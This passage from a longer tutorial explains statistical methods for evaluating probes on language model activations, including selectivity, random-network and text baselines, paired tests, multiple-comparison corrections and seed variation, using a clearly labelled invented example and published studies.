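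Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes look equally good on accuracy alone. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

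A control task measures memorising only if the activations don't make the arbitrary labels easy to learn. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through prompts scored 74.48% on the control task. By that measure it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The control score was probably high because each arbitrary label depends only on the word's identity, which a language model's activations usually contain. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object to the design of control tasks. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in a control task, so the best strategy is pure memorising and the task hardly resembles language.

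Low selectivity is hard to interpret. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for two properties of words: the dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and the inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes for the dictionary form were 80% to 100% accurate in early layers, yet their selectivity was near zero. Selectivity for inflection was 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations account for most of the dictionary-form result, though they add that there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from. A simpler reason to expect low selectivity is that a probe that can identify the word will do well on both the real and the arbitrary task, leaving little difference between the two scores.

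High selectivity also has limits, because a classifier that only counts the words in a prompt could predict the real labels and fail on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, does treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

Control labels are more useful when they test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took activations from points along a model's written reasoning and tested which ones helped the model reach the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations from the same position the same random label, which a probe could learn only by reading position. Another shuffled the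 real labels among activations from the same position. In the layers the study focused on, all 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they must have used something besides position.

The researcher with the geography prompts could similarly give each country an arbitrary "yes" or "no" label and check whether a probe can predict the label in new templates. If it can, her probes can recognise countries, and she should check that no country appears more often in true statements than in false ones.

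### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this experiment. The standard analysis of the time reported parts of the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

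The paper reproduces this mistake in BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Some of the resulting activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, at p < 0.05. These correlations were individually weak and would probably not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. The harder cases are probes that clearly and repeatedly beat guessing but do only slightly better than a probe on a random network.

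To find them, the paper compares a trained network with many random ones of the same design. It uses the permutation formula, with B random networks in place of B shuffles. The null hypothesis is now that the trained network's score is typical of random networks.

The first of three experiments used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged BERT's activations over each sentence, trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether the review was positive, and did the same for 100 random versions of BERT. The probe on the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. Its lead over the probes on the random networks grew in the later layers but was not statistically significant at any layer.

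The second experiment tested parts of speech, with 500 sentences and again 100 random networks. Every layer of the trained network looked informative when compared with a majority-class guess. Only the middle layers remained significant when compared with the random networks, and their effects were much smaller.

The third revisited a well-known finding that language models contain a map of the world. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, as the model read their names. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the model's learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the end of the network, the trained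 model was about 25 standard deviations above the models with random layers. So the layers add geographical information that a linear probe can read, but much of what the probe finds is already in the embeddings.

The paper warns against concluding that a layer lacks information because it fails this test. A token's embedding already reveals a good deal about its part of speech, and much of that remains after a pass through random layers. The test measures what the trained network adds, which can be very little. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a study of a network that designs drug molecules, probes predicted every chemical property almost as well from an untrained network as from the trained one, with a gap of at most 0.036. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Yet only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had changed something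 these probes couldn't detect.

Trained language models can also score clearly higher than random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three recent models for individual groups of activations with a recognisable meaning. The trained versions scored 0.763 to 0.844 and the random ones 0.603 to 0.679. But the comparison used only one random copy of each model (B = 1), so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2, and a single copy doesn't show how much random networks vary.

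For seven models, even 100 random copies of each may be too few. A correction for seven tests requires p below about 0.007, but the smallest p-value that 100 copies can give is 0.0099, so no result could pass. The researcher would need at least 139 copies of each model. The copies require no language model training, but each has to process every prompt.

A researcher who wants to know what a particular part of training contributed can choose a different baseline. Randomising the layers and keeping the embeddings, as in the map experiment, isolates the layers' contribution. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares probes on a network before its first training step with probes on the same network later in training, which separates what was readable at the start from what training added.

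### The wording of the prompts

A trained network can easily beat random ones just by making the words of the prompt easier to read. To check for this, researchers train a classifier that never sees the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical method. For each prompt, it counts how often each word occurs, gives more weight to rare words, and trains the same kind of linear classifier on these counts as on the activations. It also tries pairs of words, sequences of three to five letters, and the length of the prompt alone. In its tests of probes for unsafe requests, the letter sequences did best among these baselines.

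*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this a rule, counting a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats both the majority class and a text classifier. The paper reports the probe's lead over the better of the two in percentage points. This seems a sensible default, and it would have made many earlier results look different. In the study of knowledge and reasoning, for example, letter sequences did nearly as well as the activations of all five models.

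In other studies, probes still clearly outperform text classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed models for what a request would require of them, such as an action in the outside world. It used 220 requests with deliberately misleading words to break the link between wording and label. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got 79% right on the feature that each request was designed to disguise. Three text classifiers, including one that used sentence representations from another neural network, got about 62%.

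A probe can beat a text classifier overall but do worse on some categories. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to identify the steps in models' written reasoning. The probes beat the best text classifier overall in all three models. But the text classifier was slightly better at identifying steps that broke a problem into parts, because models tend to introduce those steps with stock phrases.

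When a probe reads activations before the model has written anything, the network has computed them entirely from the prompt, so beating a text classifier doesn't show that they contain information the prompt lacks. A powerful enough classifier could in principle repeat that computation and match any probe. The comparison shows whether the information is easier to read from the activations than from word counts. A stronger text classifier is harder to beat, but it isn't always a fairer test. If the researcher used another large language model to read the statements, it might beat all seven probes by recalling the world's capitals, and she would learn nothing about wording cues.

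Careful prompts reduce the problem without removing it. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, probed seven models for concepts such as ambition and envy. They wrote their examples in pairs with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. A probe on the final token's embedding, before the first layer, scored close to 50%. This shows that the last token alone doesn't reveal the concept, but that embedding has no information about the rest of the sentence. One of their examples of ambition begins "I aim to reach", and a text classifier could learn to identify ambition from the word "aim".

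### The model's confidence

When the label describes the model's own behaviour, such as whether its answer will be correct, the probe can also be compared with a prediction made from the model's output. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A wide spread of probability indicates uncertainty, and uncertain answers are more often wrong. Entropy measures this spread, and is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probabilities become more equal. A probe that only recovers this uncertainty may have found a real effect, but it adds little to what the output already shows.

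Output confidence is often hard to beat. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), Roy and colleagues predicted whether code written by two models would work. The probe's AUROC was slightly higher than output entropy's in one model (0.842 vs. 0.838) and lower than a confidence measure's in the other (0.677 vs. 0.703).

The choice of comparison can decide whether a probe looks impressive. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict which groups of physics questions would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe beat a word-count classifier by 0.11, but it beat output entropy by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. With only 135 groups, the data are compatible with a useful advantage for either the probe or output entropy.

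Whether a probe beats its baseline can also depend on which examples the researcher includes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a probe beat entropy in three models when the data included questions the models had declined to answer. When the task was to separate uncertain errors from confident ones, entropy did better, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 against 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe.

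Question difficulty is another possible explanation for a probe's success, since the probe may learn to recognise hard questions instead of wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared activations from early in the reasoning with a baseline that combined difficulty, confidence and answer length. Across different questions, the activations added little. They could still help to tell right answers from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty can't explain the result.

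### Testing the difference

Suppose the researcher trains a word-count classifier on her geography statements, and it gets 525 of the 1,000 test prompts right, or 52.5%. Because it doesn't use activations, this score is the same for all seven models. Its p-value against 50% is 0.057, while those of the probes on A, B, D and F are below 0.05. This doesn't show that these four probes beat the text classifier, since B's probe got only four more prompts right than the classifier did.

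The text classifier would get a different score on different prompts, so it would also be wrong to treat 52.5% as a fixed bar. The test should use the paired difference, which compares the two classifiers prompt by prompt. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which one classifier is right and the other wrong, because the rest give no evidence about which is better. If neither is better, each classifier is equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these prompts.

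In these invented data, each probe disagrees with the text classifier on about 300 prompts:

| Model | Only the probe right | Only the text classifier right | Probe's lead in points | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 154 | 145 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| B | 152 | 148 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| C | 148 | 152 | −0.4 | 0.61 |
| D | 157 | 144 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| E | 144 | 157 | −1.3 | 0.79 |
| F | 158 | 142 | 1.6 | 0.19 |
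| G | 150 | 151 | −0.1 | 0.55 |

For F, the p-value is the probability of at least 158 heads in 300 coin flips, which is 0.19. No probe comes close to significance, and three of the seven do worse than the word-count classifier. On average, the seven probes beat guessing by 2.8 points but the word-count classifier by only 0.3.

The standard error of the difference is the square root of the number of disagreements divided by the number of prompts: √300/1,000, or 1.73 points. If the classifiers' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 500 prompts and the standard error would be 2.24 points. The more often two classifiers agree, the smaller the lead the test can detect. Here a probe needs a lead of 30 prompts, or three points, for p < 0.05. A probe that truly beat the text classifier by three points would reach that lead only about half the time, so the table doesn't show that the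 activations add nothing.

McNemar's test treats prompts as independent. *From Behavior to Mechanism* could reasonably use it to compare models on a shared set of separate items, but the geography prompts come from 50 templates. A paired permutation test can account for this. For each template, the researcher flips a coin and, if it lands heads, swaps the probe's and the text classifier's scores on all 20 variants. She then recalculates the overall difference. After 9,999 rounds, she applies the usual formula, which gives a p-value of at least 0.0001. If the differences within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the p-value for F rises from 0.19 to about 0.3.

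Both tests treat the trained classifiers as fixed, so they don't allow for the chance that a new training set would have produced a better probe or a worse text classifier. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model was trained on test questions, includes this variation. It shuffles the labels, obtains new predictions from the probe at every layer and from a baseline that uses only irrelevant features of the text, and records the probe's largest lead. However, shuffling also removes any link between the wording and the labels. The null hypothesis is therefore that neither classifier can beat chance, which may well be false for the text classifier in the geography data.

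Two classifiers can also have the same accuracy but use different information. For one of the models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the probe and output entropy had almost identical AUROCs, 0.877 and 0.879, yet combining them raised the score by 0.07 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.08). If the researcher claims that activations add information beyond the wording, she should train a third classifier on both and compare it with the text classifier using the same paired test.

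## Correcting for every layer, model and setting tried

In the invented study, the researcher probed one layer in each model and chose it before seeing any results. Most probing studies try many layers, and some also try several token positions, prompt formats or kinds of probe. Each extra test raises the chance of mistaking noise for a signal.

Suppose none of the seven models contains the information. Each test still has a 5% chance of giving p < 0.05. If the seven tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%. If the researcher probes 32 layers in each model, she runs 7 × 32 = 224 tests and should expect about 11 false positives.

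Searching also raises the best score. This table shows what happens if every probe is guessing on 1,000 independent prompts and the researcher keeps the one that does best:

| Probes tried | Chance of at least one p < 0.05 | Average score of the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 30% | 52.1% |
| 32 | 81% | 53.3% |
| 224 | over 99.9% | 54.4% |

Model A's probe scored 53.4%. If she had tried 32 independent layers in model A and reported the best one, she could have expected about that score from guessing alone. The best of 224 probes that guess at random would, on average, score higher than all seven results in the invented table.

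Layer-selection bias is the amount by which picking the best layer inflates its score. It affects real signals too, because the highest score is usually partly due to chance. If the true accuracy were 53% at each of 32 independent layers, the highest measured accuracy would average about 56.3%, and the researcher would report an effect about twice its real size.

Real layers aren't independent, so these figures exaggerate the problem. Each layer works on the output of the one before, and probes on neighbouring layers tend to get the same prompts right. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* probed every second layer and found that about eight layers typically had confidence intervals that overlapped the best layer's. Still, picking the best layer in that study could produce a score well above guessing even with shuffled labels.

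### Which tests belong together

A family of tests is a set of tests whose errors a researcher wants to control together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in that set, which is 30% in the example above.

The family of tests to correct for includes everything a researcher tried, even what she left out of the paper. If she reports one result for each of the seven models, from a layer she chose beforehand, the family has seven tests. If she reports each model's best layer out of 32, it has 7 × 32 = 224. If she also tried two token positions, two kinds of probe and three prompt formats, it has 224 × 12 = 2,688.

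Splitting one large family of tests into many small ones makes a correction more lenient. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested whether different layers of a language model predict brain activity equally well in 416 regions. It corrected for the 416 regions separately for each pair of layers, and a 12-layer model has 66 pairs. If no two layers differed anywhere, we would still expect false positives in about three of the 66 pairs. That is acceptable for asking where two particular layers differ, but not for searching all the pairs for the most striking difference.

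Researchers can at least say which family of tests they used. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four states, such as wellbeing and focus, in eight models, and compared the probes' scores with the models' own numerical ratings of those states. Their appendix lists the test and the family for every mark of significance in the main figures. Many of the families contain the 32 combinations of model and state. In 13 of the 32, the probe score taken before the model read the rating question had a significant positive association with the model's rating.

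Some researchers reject such corrections. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that the evidence for one association doesn't change because a researcher also looked at another. He thought that scientists seldom have reason to believe chance explains everything in their data, and that correcting for this possibility hides real effects. Someone who uses only model F might agree, since it makes no difference to her whether the researcher also tested model E.

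Rothman's argument works only if nobody singled out F for its high score. The highest of seven scores is usually higher than a single score, even when all seven probes perform at chance. Chance is also a realistic explanation when someone searches 32 layers for a signal that may not exist. The argument is therefore much stronger for seven named models that are all reported than for the layers within each model.

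*In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* (Gelman, 2014) contrasts Andrew Gelman's 2012 paper on why researchers usually needn't worry about multiple comparisons with his later one on why they should. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The 2012 paper recommends fitting one statistical model to all the comparisons, which pulls extreme results towards the average. This requires the researcher to include every comparison, whereas the later paper is about comparisons that never appear in the analysis.

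### Choices that depend on the data

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that a researcher can have a multiple-comparisons problem even if she performs only one analysis. A p-value depends on her whole procedure, including what she would have done with different data.

Suppose a researcher plots her activations and notices that true and false statements separate better at the last token than in an average over all tokens. She trains one probe, on the last token, and gets p = 0.04. If the average had looked better, she would have used that instead and could have defended the choice just as easily. This raises her false-positive rate even if she isn't deliberately searching for a significant result and doesn't realize she had a choice. If the two options give independent results and she always follows the more promising one, the rate is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%, and with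 ten such options it is 40%.

*The Statistical Crisis in Science*, a later version of Gelman and Loken's argument published in American Scientist, uses the example of a hypothesis that political partisanship and the context of a mathematics problem together affect how well people solve it. Many comparisons could count as support for this hypothesis. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Michael Wiebe, an economics student, points out that the researchers could have reported an effect in men but not women, or the reverse, and asks whether this is just ordinary multiple testing. The arithmetic is the same, but the researcher here doesn't have a list of the tests she ran, as she would in ordinary multiple testing.

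These choices begin when researchers process their data, as the title of that post also points out. In discussing *the garden of forking paths*, Rubin (2017) gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if it makes the scale less reliable in her sample. In another sample she might have kept it. A researcher using probes does something similar if she removes templates that gave odd results, or prompts that a model seemed to misunderstand.

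Bonferroni and similar corrections don't work when nobody knows how many tests to correct for. Researchers can prevent this problem by writing down the analysis plan first, and they can check whether a result holds by testing it on new prompts. If a researcher can express her choices as code, such as "use whichever token position separates the training examples better", she can also repeat them inside a permutation test. Otherwise, she can run every reasonable version of the analysis and report all the results, much as Noël did with 12 implementations of one probing method.

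### Three corrections for seven p-values

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and counts a test as significant if its p-value is at or below the result. With seven tests, the threshold is 0.05/7 ≈ 0.0071.

Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on. At the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, the researcher stops and treats that result and all the remaining ones as not significant.

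The Benjamini–Hochberg method also sorts the p-values, but it gives the smallest a threshold of 0.05 × 1/7, the second smallest 0.05 × 2/7, and the *i*th smallest 0.05 × *i*/7. The researcher finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then counts it and every smaller one as significant, even those that missed their own thresholds.

Here are the three methods applied to the invented p-values, with an extra decimal place because one of the comparisons is close:

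| Model | p | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.0048 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| D | 0.0081 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| A | 0.0158 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| B | 0.0333 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| G | 0.0645 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| C | 0.0921 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| E | 0.2239 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
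| Models kept | A, B, D, F if uncorrected | F | D, F | A, D, F |

So the same data give four, three, two or one models with a significant effect, depending on the correction. D passes Holm's test but would have failed with one fewer right answer out of 1,000.

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. For Bonferroni, this is because the probability of at least one false positive in seven tests can't exceed the sum of the tests' individual false positive probabilities, which is at most 7 × 0.05/7 = 0.05. This bound holds however the tests depend on one another.

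Holm's thresholds are less strict than Bonferroni's, but they still keep the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose the null hypothesis is true for *k* of the seven models. The first of these *k* p-values in the sorted list has at most 7 − *k* others before it, so its threshold is at most 0.05/*k*. A false positive therefore requires the smallest of the *k* p-values to fall below 0.05/*k*, and by Bonferroni's argument the probability of that is at most 5%. Holm's method also works under any dependence between the p-values, and it never keeps fewer results than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except as a quick check.

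Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant (zero if there are none). If many researchers used it at 5%, the share of false positives among each one's significant results would average at most 5%. This study has three discoveries, A, D and F, so its actual share must be zero, one third, two thirds or all. The 5% limit applies to the average, so it doesn't mean that each of the three has a 95% chance of being real.

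The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also for certain kinds of positive dependence. The seven probes probably nearly meet this condition, because prompts that are easy for one are likely to be easy for the others. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence, but divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7 ≈ 2.59. None of the seven models would pass this version, so here it is stricter than Bonferroni.

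None of these methods fixes a p-value that was calculated wrongly. Once the researcher accounts for the 50 templates, the smallest of the seven p-values is 0.064, and no result is significant under any of the three corrections.

### Corrections in recent studies

The choice of correction method can also determine which real results count as significant. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad used Holm's method across the five models they had probed for knowledge and reasoning, with p-values of 0.0016 to 0.0042. All five results passed at their 0.01 level. Two would have failed under Bonferroni, which requires a p-value of at most 0.002.

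In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied models that invent academic references. In one model, they tested whether probes for errors in five parts of a reference, such as the authors or the year, did better or worse in deeper layers. They mention no correction for the five tests. Four of the p-values were below 0.003, and the fifth, for the place of publication, was 0.037. The fifth result would not be significant under a Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at 0.01. It would remain significant under Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg, because both compare the largest p-value with 0.05 once the smaller ones have passed.

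The fifth smallest p-value from the ten pairwise comparisons of these trends is 0.020. The threshold for that rank is 0.0083 under Holm and 0.025 under Benjamini–Hochberg, so the result is significant only under Benjamini–Hochberg. A more serious problem is that the tests treat layers as independent observations. Neighbouring layers are so similar that the original p-values are probably far too small, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix that.

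Larger studies tend to use Benjamini–Hochberg. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can control their own activations in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. They told each model to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score. They calculated the score from a probe on the model's activations, but didn't tell the model this. They compared sessions that rewarded a high probe output with sessions that rewarded a low one. Three data sets, four models, five layers and two outcome measures made 120 tests, which they treated as one family.

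After correction, 45 of the 120 tests were significant. Without correction, chance alone would give six. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about two of the 45 should be false positives on average. Aoki and colleagues still conclude that the models didn't show reliable control. The effects were small, and 24 of the 45 came from one data set of film reviews.

Aoki and colleagues published the corrected and uncorrected p-values for all 120 tests, and these support this caution. The tests were one-sided, so a p-value near 1 means that the difference went the wrong way. The p-value was above 0.99 in at least 11 of the 60 tests of probe output, whereas noise alone would produce fewer than one on average. The feedback evidently shifted the activations, but often away from the rewarded direction, which is hard to describe as control.

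*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) also ran 120 tests but used Bonferroni at the 1% level, which gives a threshold of 0.01/120 ≈ 0.00008. The neurofeedback study had 45 significant results out of 120, so its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is about 0.019, more than 200 times higher. Both are reasonable, since a table whose every entry should be reliable needs a stricter threshold than a survey of where effects might be.

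Some researchers also require results to agree across models. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) corrected across layers with Benjamini–Hochberg, then reported a depth as significant only if it passed in the same direction in all four models. This is a demanding rule. If the invented researcher required significance in all seven models, even without correction, a true three-point effect in every model would pass only about 3% of the time (0.6⁷), because each test has 60% power.

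### One permutation test for the whole search

The methods above start from separate p-values and make no use of how the tests are related. In a 1993 book, Westfall and Young described how to take the relationships into account by shuffling the data. For 32 layers in seven models, a maximum-statistic test works like this:

1. Train the 224 probes on the real labels and record the best layer's score in each model.
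2. Shuffle the labels once, and use the same shuffled list for every layer and every model.
3. Retrain all 224 probes, choose each model's best layer again, and record the highest score among the seven models.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, keeping the list of highest scores.
5. For each model, count how many of these maxima are at least as high as its real best score, and turn the count into a p-value with the usual permutation formula.

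The p-values from step 5 account for the whole search. If no model has the signal, a false positive anywhere requires the highest real score to be among the top 5% of the maxima, which happens 5% of the time. When some models do have the signal, the chance of a false positive among the others is still at most 5%, provided that the signal in one model doesn't change the distribution of noise in the others. When labels follow templates or tasks, step 2 has to account for that, as it would in a test of one probe.

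Using the same shuffled list everywhere preserves the correlation between layers. A shuffle that scores high at layer 15 usually scores high at layers 14 and 16 too, so the three layers provide about one chance of a high score, where independent layers would provide three. This lowers the maxima, so a real score doesn't have to be as high to exceed them.

The more correlated the probes' predictions are, the further the maximum test's threshold falls below Bonferroni's. With 1,000 independent prompts, Bonferroni over 224 tests requires an accuracy of about 55.6%, regardless of the correlation. If all 224 probes were independent, the maximum test would require nearly the same accuracy. If all the layers in each model gave identical predictions, there would effectively be only seven tests, and the maximum test would require 53.9%. Real models fall between these extremes, so a best-layer score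 of 54.1%, like model F's, could pass or fail the maximum test depending on how similar the layers' predictions are.

Some layers give noisier scores than others, and the noisiest can produce most of the maxima. Converting each score to a z-value or p-value before taking the maximum makes scores comparable across layers.

The maximum test and Benjamini–Hochberg can give very different results. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad measured how far apart knowledge and reasoning questions were at 96 sites in OLMo. With Benjamini–Hochberg, 90 of the 96 sites were significant. But when they shuffled the labels of whole subjects and took the best site each time, 7.2% of the shuffles equalled or exceeded the real maximum.

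Both results can be right. When 90 of 96 sites pass, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is 0.05 × 90/96 ≈ 0.047, barely stricter than the uncorrected 0.05. The sites also depend heavily on one another, so one chance division of the subjects can make dozens of them significant together. The false discovery rate is an average over repeated studies, and with such strong dependence it could mean no false positives in most studies and nearly a hundred in a few. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad therefore warn against reading the number of significant sites as the size of an effect. But they found that shuffled labels rarely produced as many as 90 (p = 0.0016), which suggests a weak difference spread over much of the network, with no site that stands out.

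### How many shuffles a correction needs

Bonferroni over 224 tests requires p ≤ 0.05/224 ≈ 0.00022. Because the smallest permutation p-value is 1/(B + 1) for B shuffles, the correction needs at least 4,479 shuffles per test, or about a million retrained probes. Even then, a result passes only if the real score exceeds every shuffled one. The maximum test compares against a single list, so 999 shuffles are enough. They require about 224,000 probes and allow p-values as low as 0.001.

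Too few shuffles can make a correction impossible to pass. *From Behavior to Mechanism* probed every fourth layer with 200 shuffles per layer, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/201 ≈ 0.005. Models of the size it probed, 70 billion parameters, typically have about 80 layers, which would mean 20 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. No layer could pass that threshold, however strong its signal. Layers could pass a Benjamini–Hochberg correction if at least two of them reached the smallest possible p-value.

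When only a few shuffles are possible, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction tends to pass either many sites or none. In a smaller experiment with ten subjects, the lowest p-value Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad could get was about 0.008, so at least 16 of a model's 96 sites had to reach about that level before any could pass. Probes were significant at 81 sites in one model, 70 in another and none in a third.

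Retraining the probe for each shuffle of the labels can take little compute. *Excess Separability* uses a probe whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels. The matrix depends only on the activations, so it needs calculating only once, and each shuffle then takes a single multiplication. Ridge regression, a common linear method, has this property, but logistic regression, the usual choice for probes, doesn't.

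Shuffling every candidate is harder when there are millions. Chen and colleagues searched for individual neurons linked to false references, with 1,769,472 candidates for each part of a reference. They fitted a classifier that uses few neurons to 20 random halves of the data and kept those it picked in more than 60% of the fits. If it picks *q* neurons per fit on average, theory bounds the expected number of false discoveries at

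q² / [(2 × 0.6 − 1) × 1,769,472].

This bound is below one as long as *q* is below about 595. It assumes that the method is equally likely to pick any irrelevant neuron, which is doubtful when some neurons are much more active than others. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the search with shuffled labels, and no neuron passed.

### Choosing the layer on separate data

A researcher can avoid correcting for the number of layers tried if she chooses the layer on one set of prompts and tests it on another. A layer that scored well by luck on the first set has no advantage on the second, so the final test counts as one test per model. She still has to correct for testing seven models, and she has to keep all variants of a template in the same set.

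Suppose she uses 200 of her 1,000 prompts to choose each model's layer and the other 800 for the test. With Bonferroni over seven models, a probe then needs an accuracy of about 54.3% to be significant, compared with 55.6% if she had used all 1,000 prompts and corrected for 224 tests. But scores on 200 prompts have a standard error of 3.5 points, so she will often miss the best layer. This hardly matters if the signal is similar in most layers. She can also choose the layer by cross-validation within the training data, which keeps all 1,000 prompts for the test.

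Martorell and Bianchi chose the layer for each probe using 40 short texts written for the purpose, then ran their analyses on separate conversations. They describe the separation at the chosen layer as optimistic because it was measured on the same 40 texts, but this doesn't bias the results from the conversations.

Choosing the layer on the test data can change a study's main estimate. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* trained probes on textbook-style medical questions and tested them on the same kind of question rewritten in the style of a patient, a clinician's notes or an informal message. The main analysis used the layer with the best test score for each model and style, and found that rewording lowered AUROC by 0.095 on average. When the layer was chosen using only textbook questions, as it would have to be before the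 other styles were seen, the drop was 0.160. Part of the difference may be real, since other layers may work better on informal language. But a hospital that had to choose a layer in advance should expect a drop closer to 0.160.

*Excess Separability* criticises an earlier probing method by Liu and colleagues for choosing a layer on a validation set without correcting for the search over layers. That correction is necessary only if the reported score also comes from the validation set, rather than from a separate test set.

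Researchers can also run fewer tests. *Excess Separability* combines the probe's accuracy at all depths into one statistic, so there is no best layer to choose. For some of their tests on the models that listed animals, Leckie and colleagues grouped each model's layers into five bands by depth, tested the bands, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg within each model. In the invented study, using five bands would reduce the number of tests from 224 to 35 and the number of shuffles needed for Bonferroni from 4,479 to 699. Averaging over a band can dilute a signal that exists in only one or two layers, but the loss should be small because neighbouring layers are usually very similar.

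## Measuring variation across seeds and reruns

After the researcher corrects for every layer she tried, each of her seven scores still comes from a single run. If she retrained the probe for model F with a different seed, it would probably not get exactly 541 prompts right. The size of the change depends on what differs between the runs, and some of the most important differences are the hardest to test.

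| Source of variation | What differs between runs | What another run requires |
|---|---|---|
| Probe initialisation | The probe's starting weights and the order of its training examples | Retraining the probe on saved activations |
| Train/test split | Which templates train the probe and which test it | Retraining the probe on saved activations |
| Sampled prompts | The templates themselves | Writing new prompts and running the language model on them |
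| Hardware | How the processor rounds and adds numbers | A second kind of processor |
| Fine-tuning seed | Random choices made while adapting a finished model to a task | Repeating the fine-tuning |
| Pretraining seed | The language model's initial weights and the order of its training text | Training the language model again |

The starting weights of a linear probe are usually the smallest source of variation. In logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, each training set has exactly one best set of weights, so probes with different starting weights should end with nearly the same weights if they train for long enough. A small spread across seeds that change only the starting weights mainly shows that training converged.

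The pretraining seed is the most expensive to vary. Hardly anyone can afford to train a large language model ten times, so researchers depend on suites that others have released. MultiBERTs contains 25 copies of BERT trained with different seeds. PolyPythias has ten copies of each of five Pythia models, but the largest has only 410 million parameters.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, shows that changing the pretraining seed can change which parts of a model perform a task. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters six times on children's stories mixed with a simple task, repeating a code word mentioned earlier. All six copies learned the task, but they relied on different attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. One copy relied mainly on four heads in the first layer, and removing them cut its accuracy from 84% to 15%. Another copy also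 used heads in its last two layers, but removing the heads in those positions from the first copy had almost no effect. On a harder version of the task, the second copy scored 66% and the first scored 33%.

If a probe finds information at layer 15 of a model, a copy pretrained with a different seed might hold it at a different layer. Retraining the probe on the first copy could never reveal this. Xu considers comparing models across seeds too expensive for models with a billion parameters or more, so nobody knows how much the pretraining seed matters for most models that people use.

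### Seven models with ten seeds each

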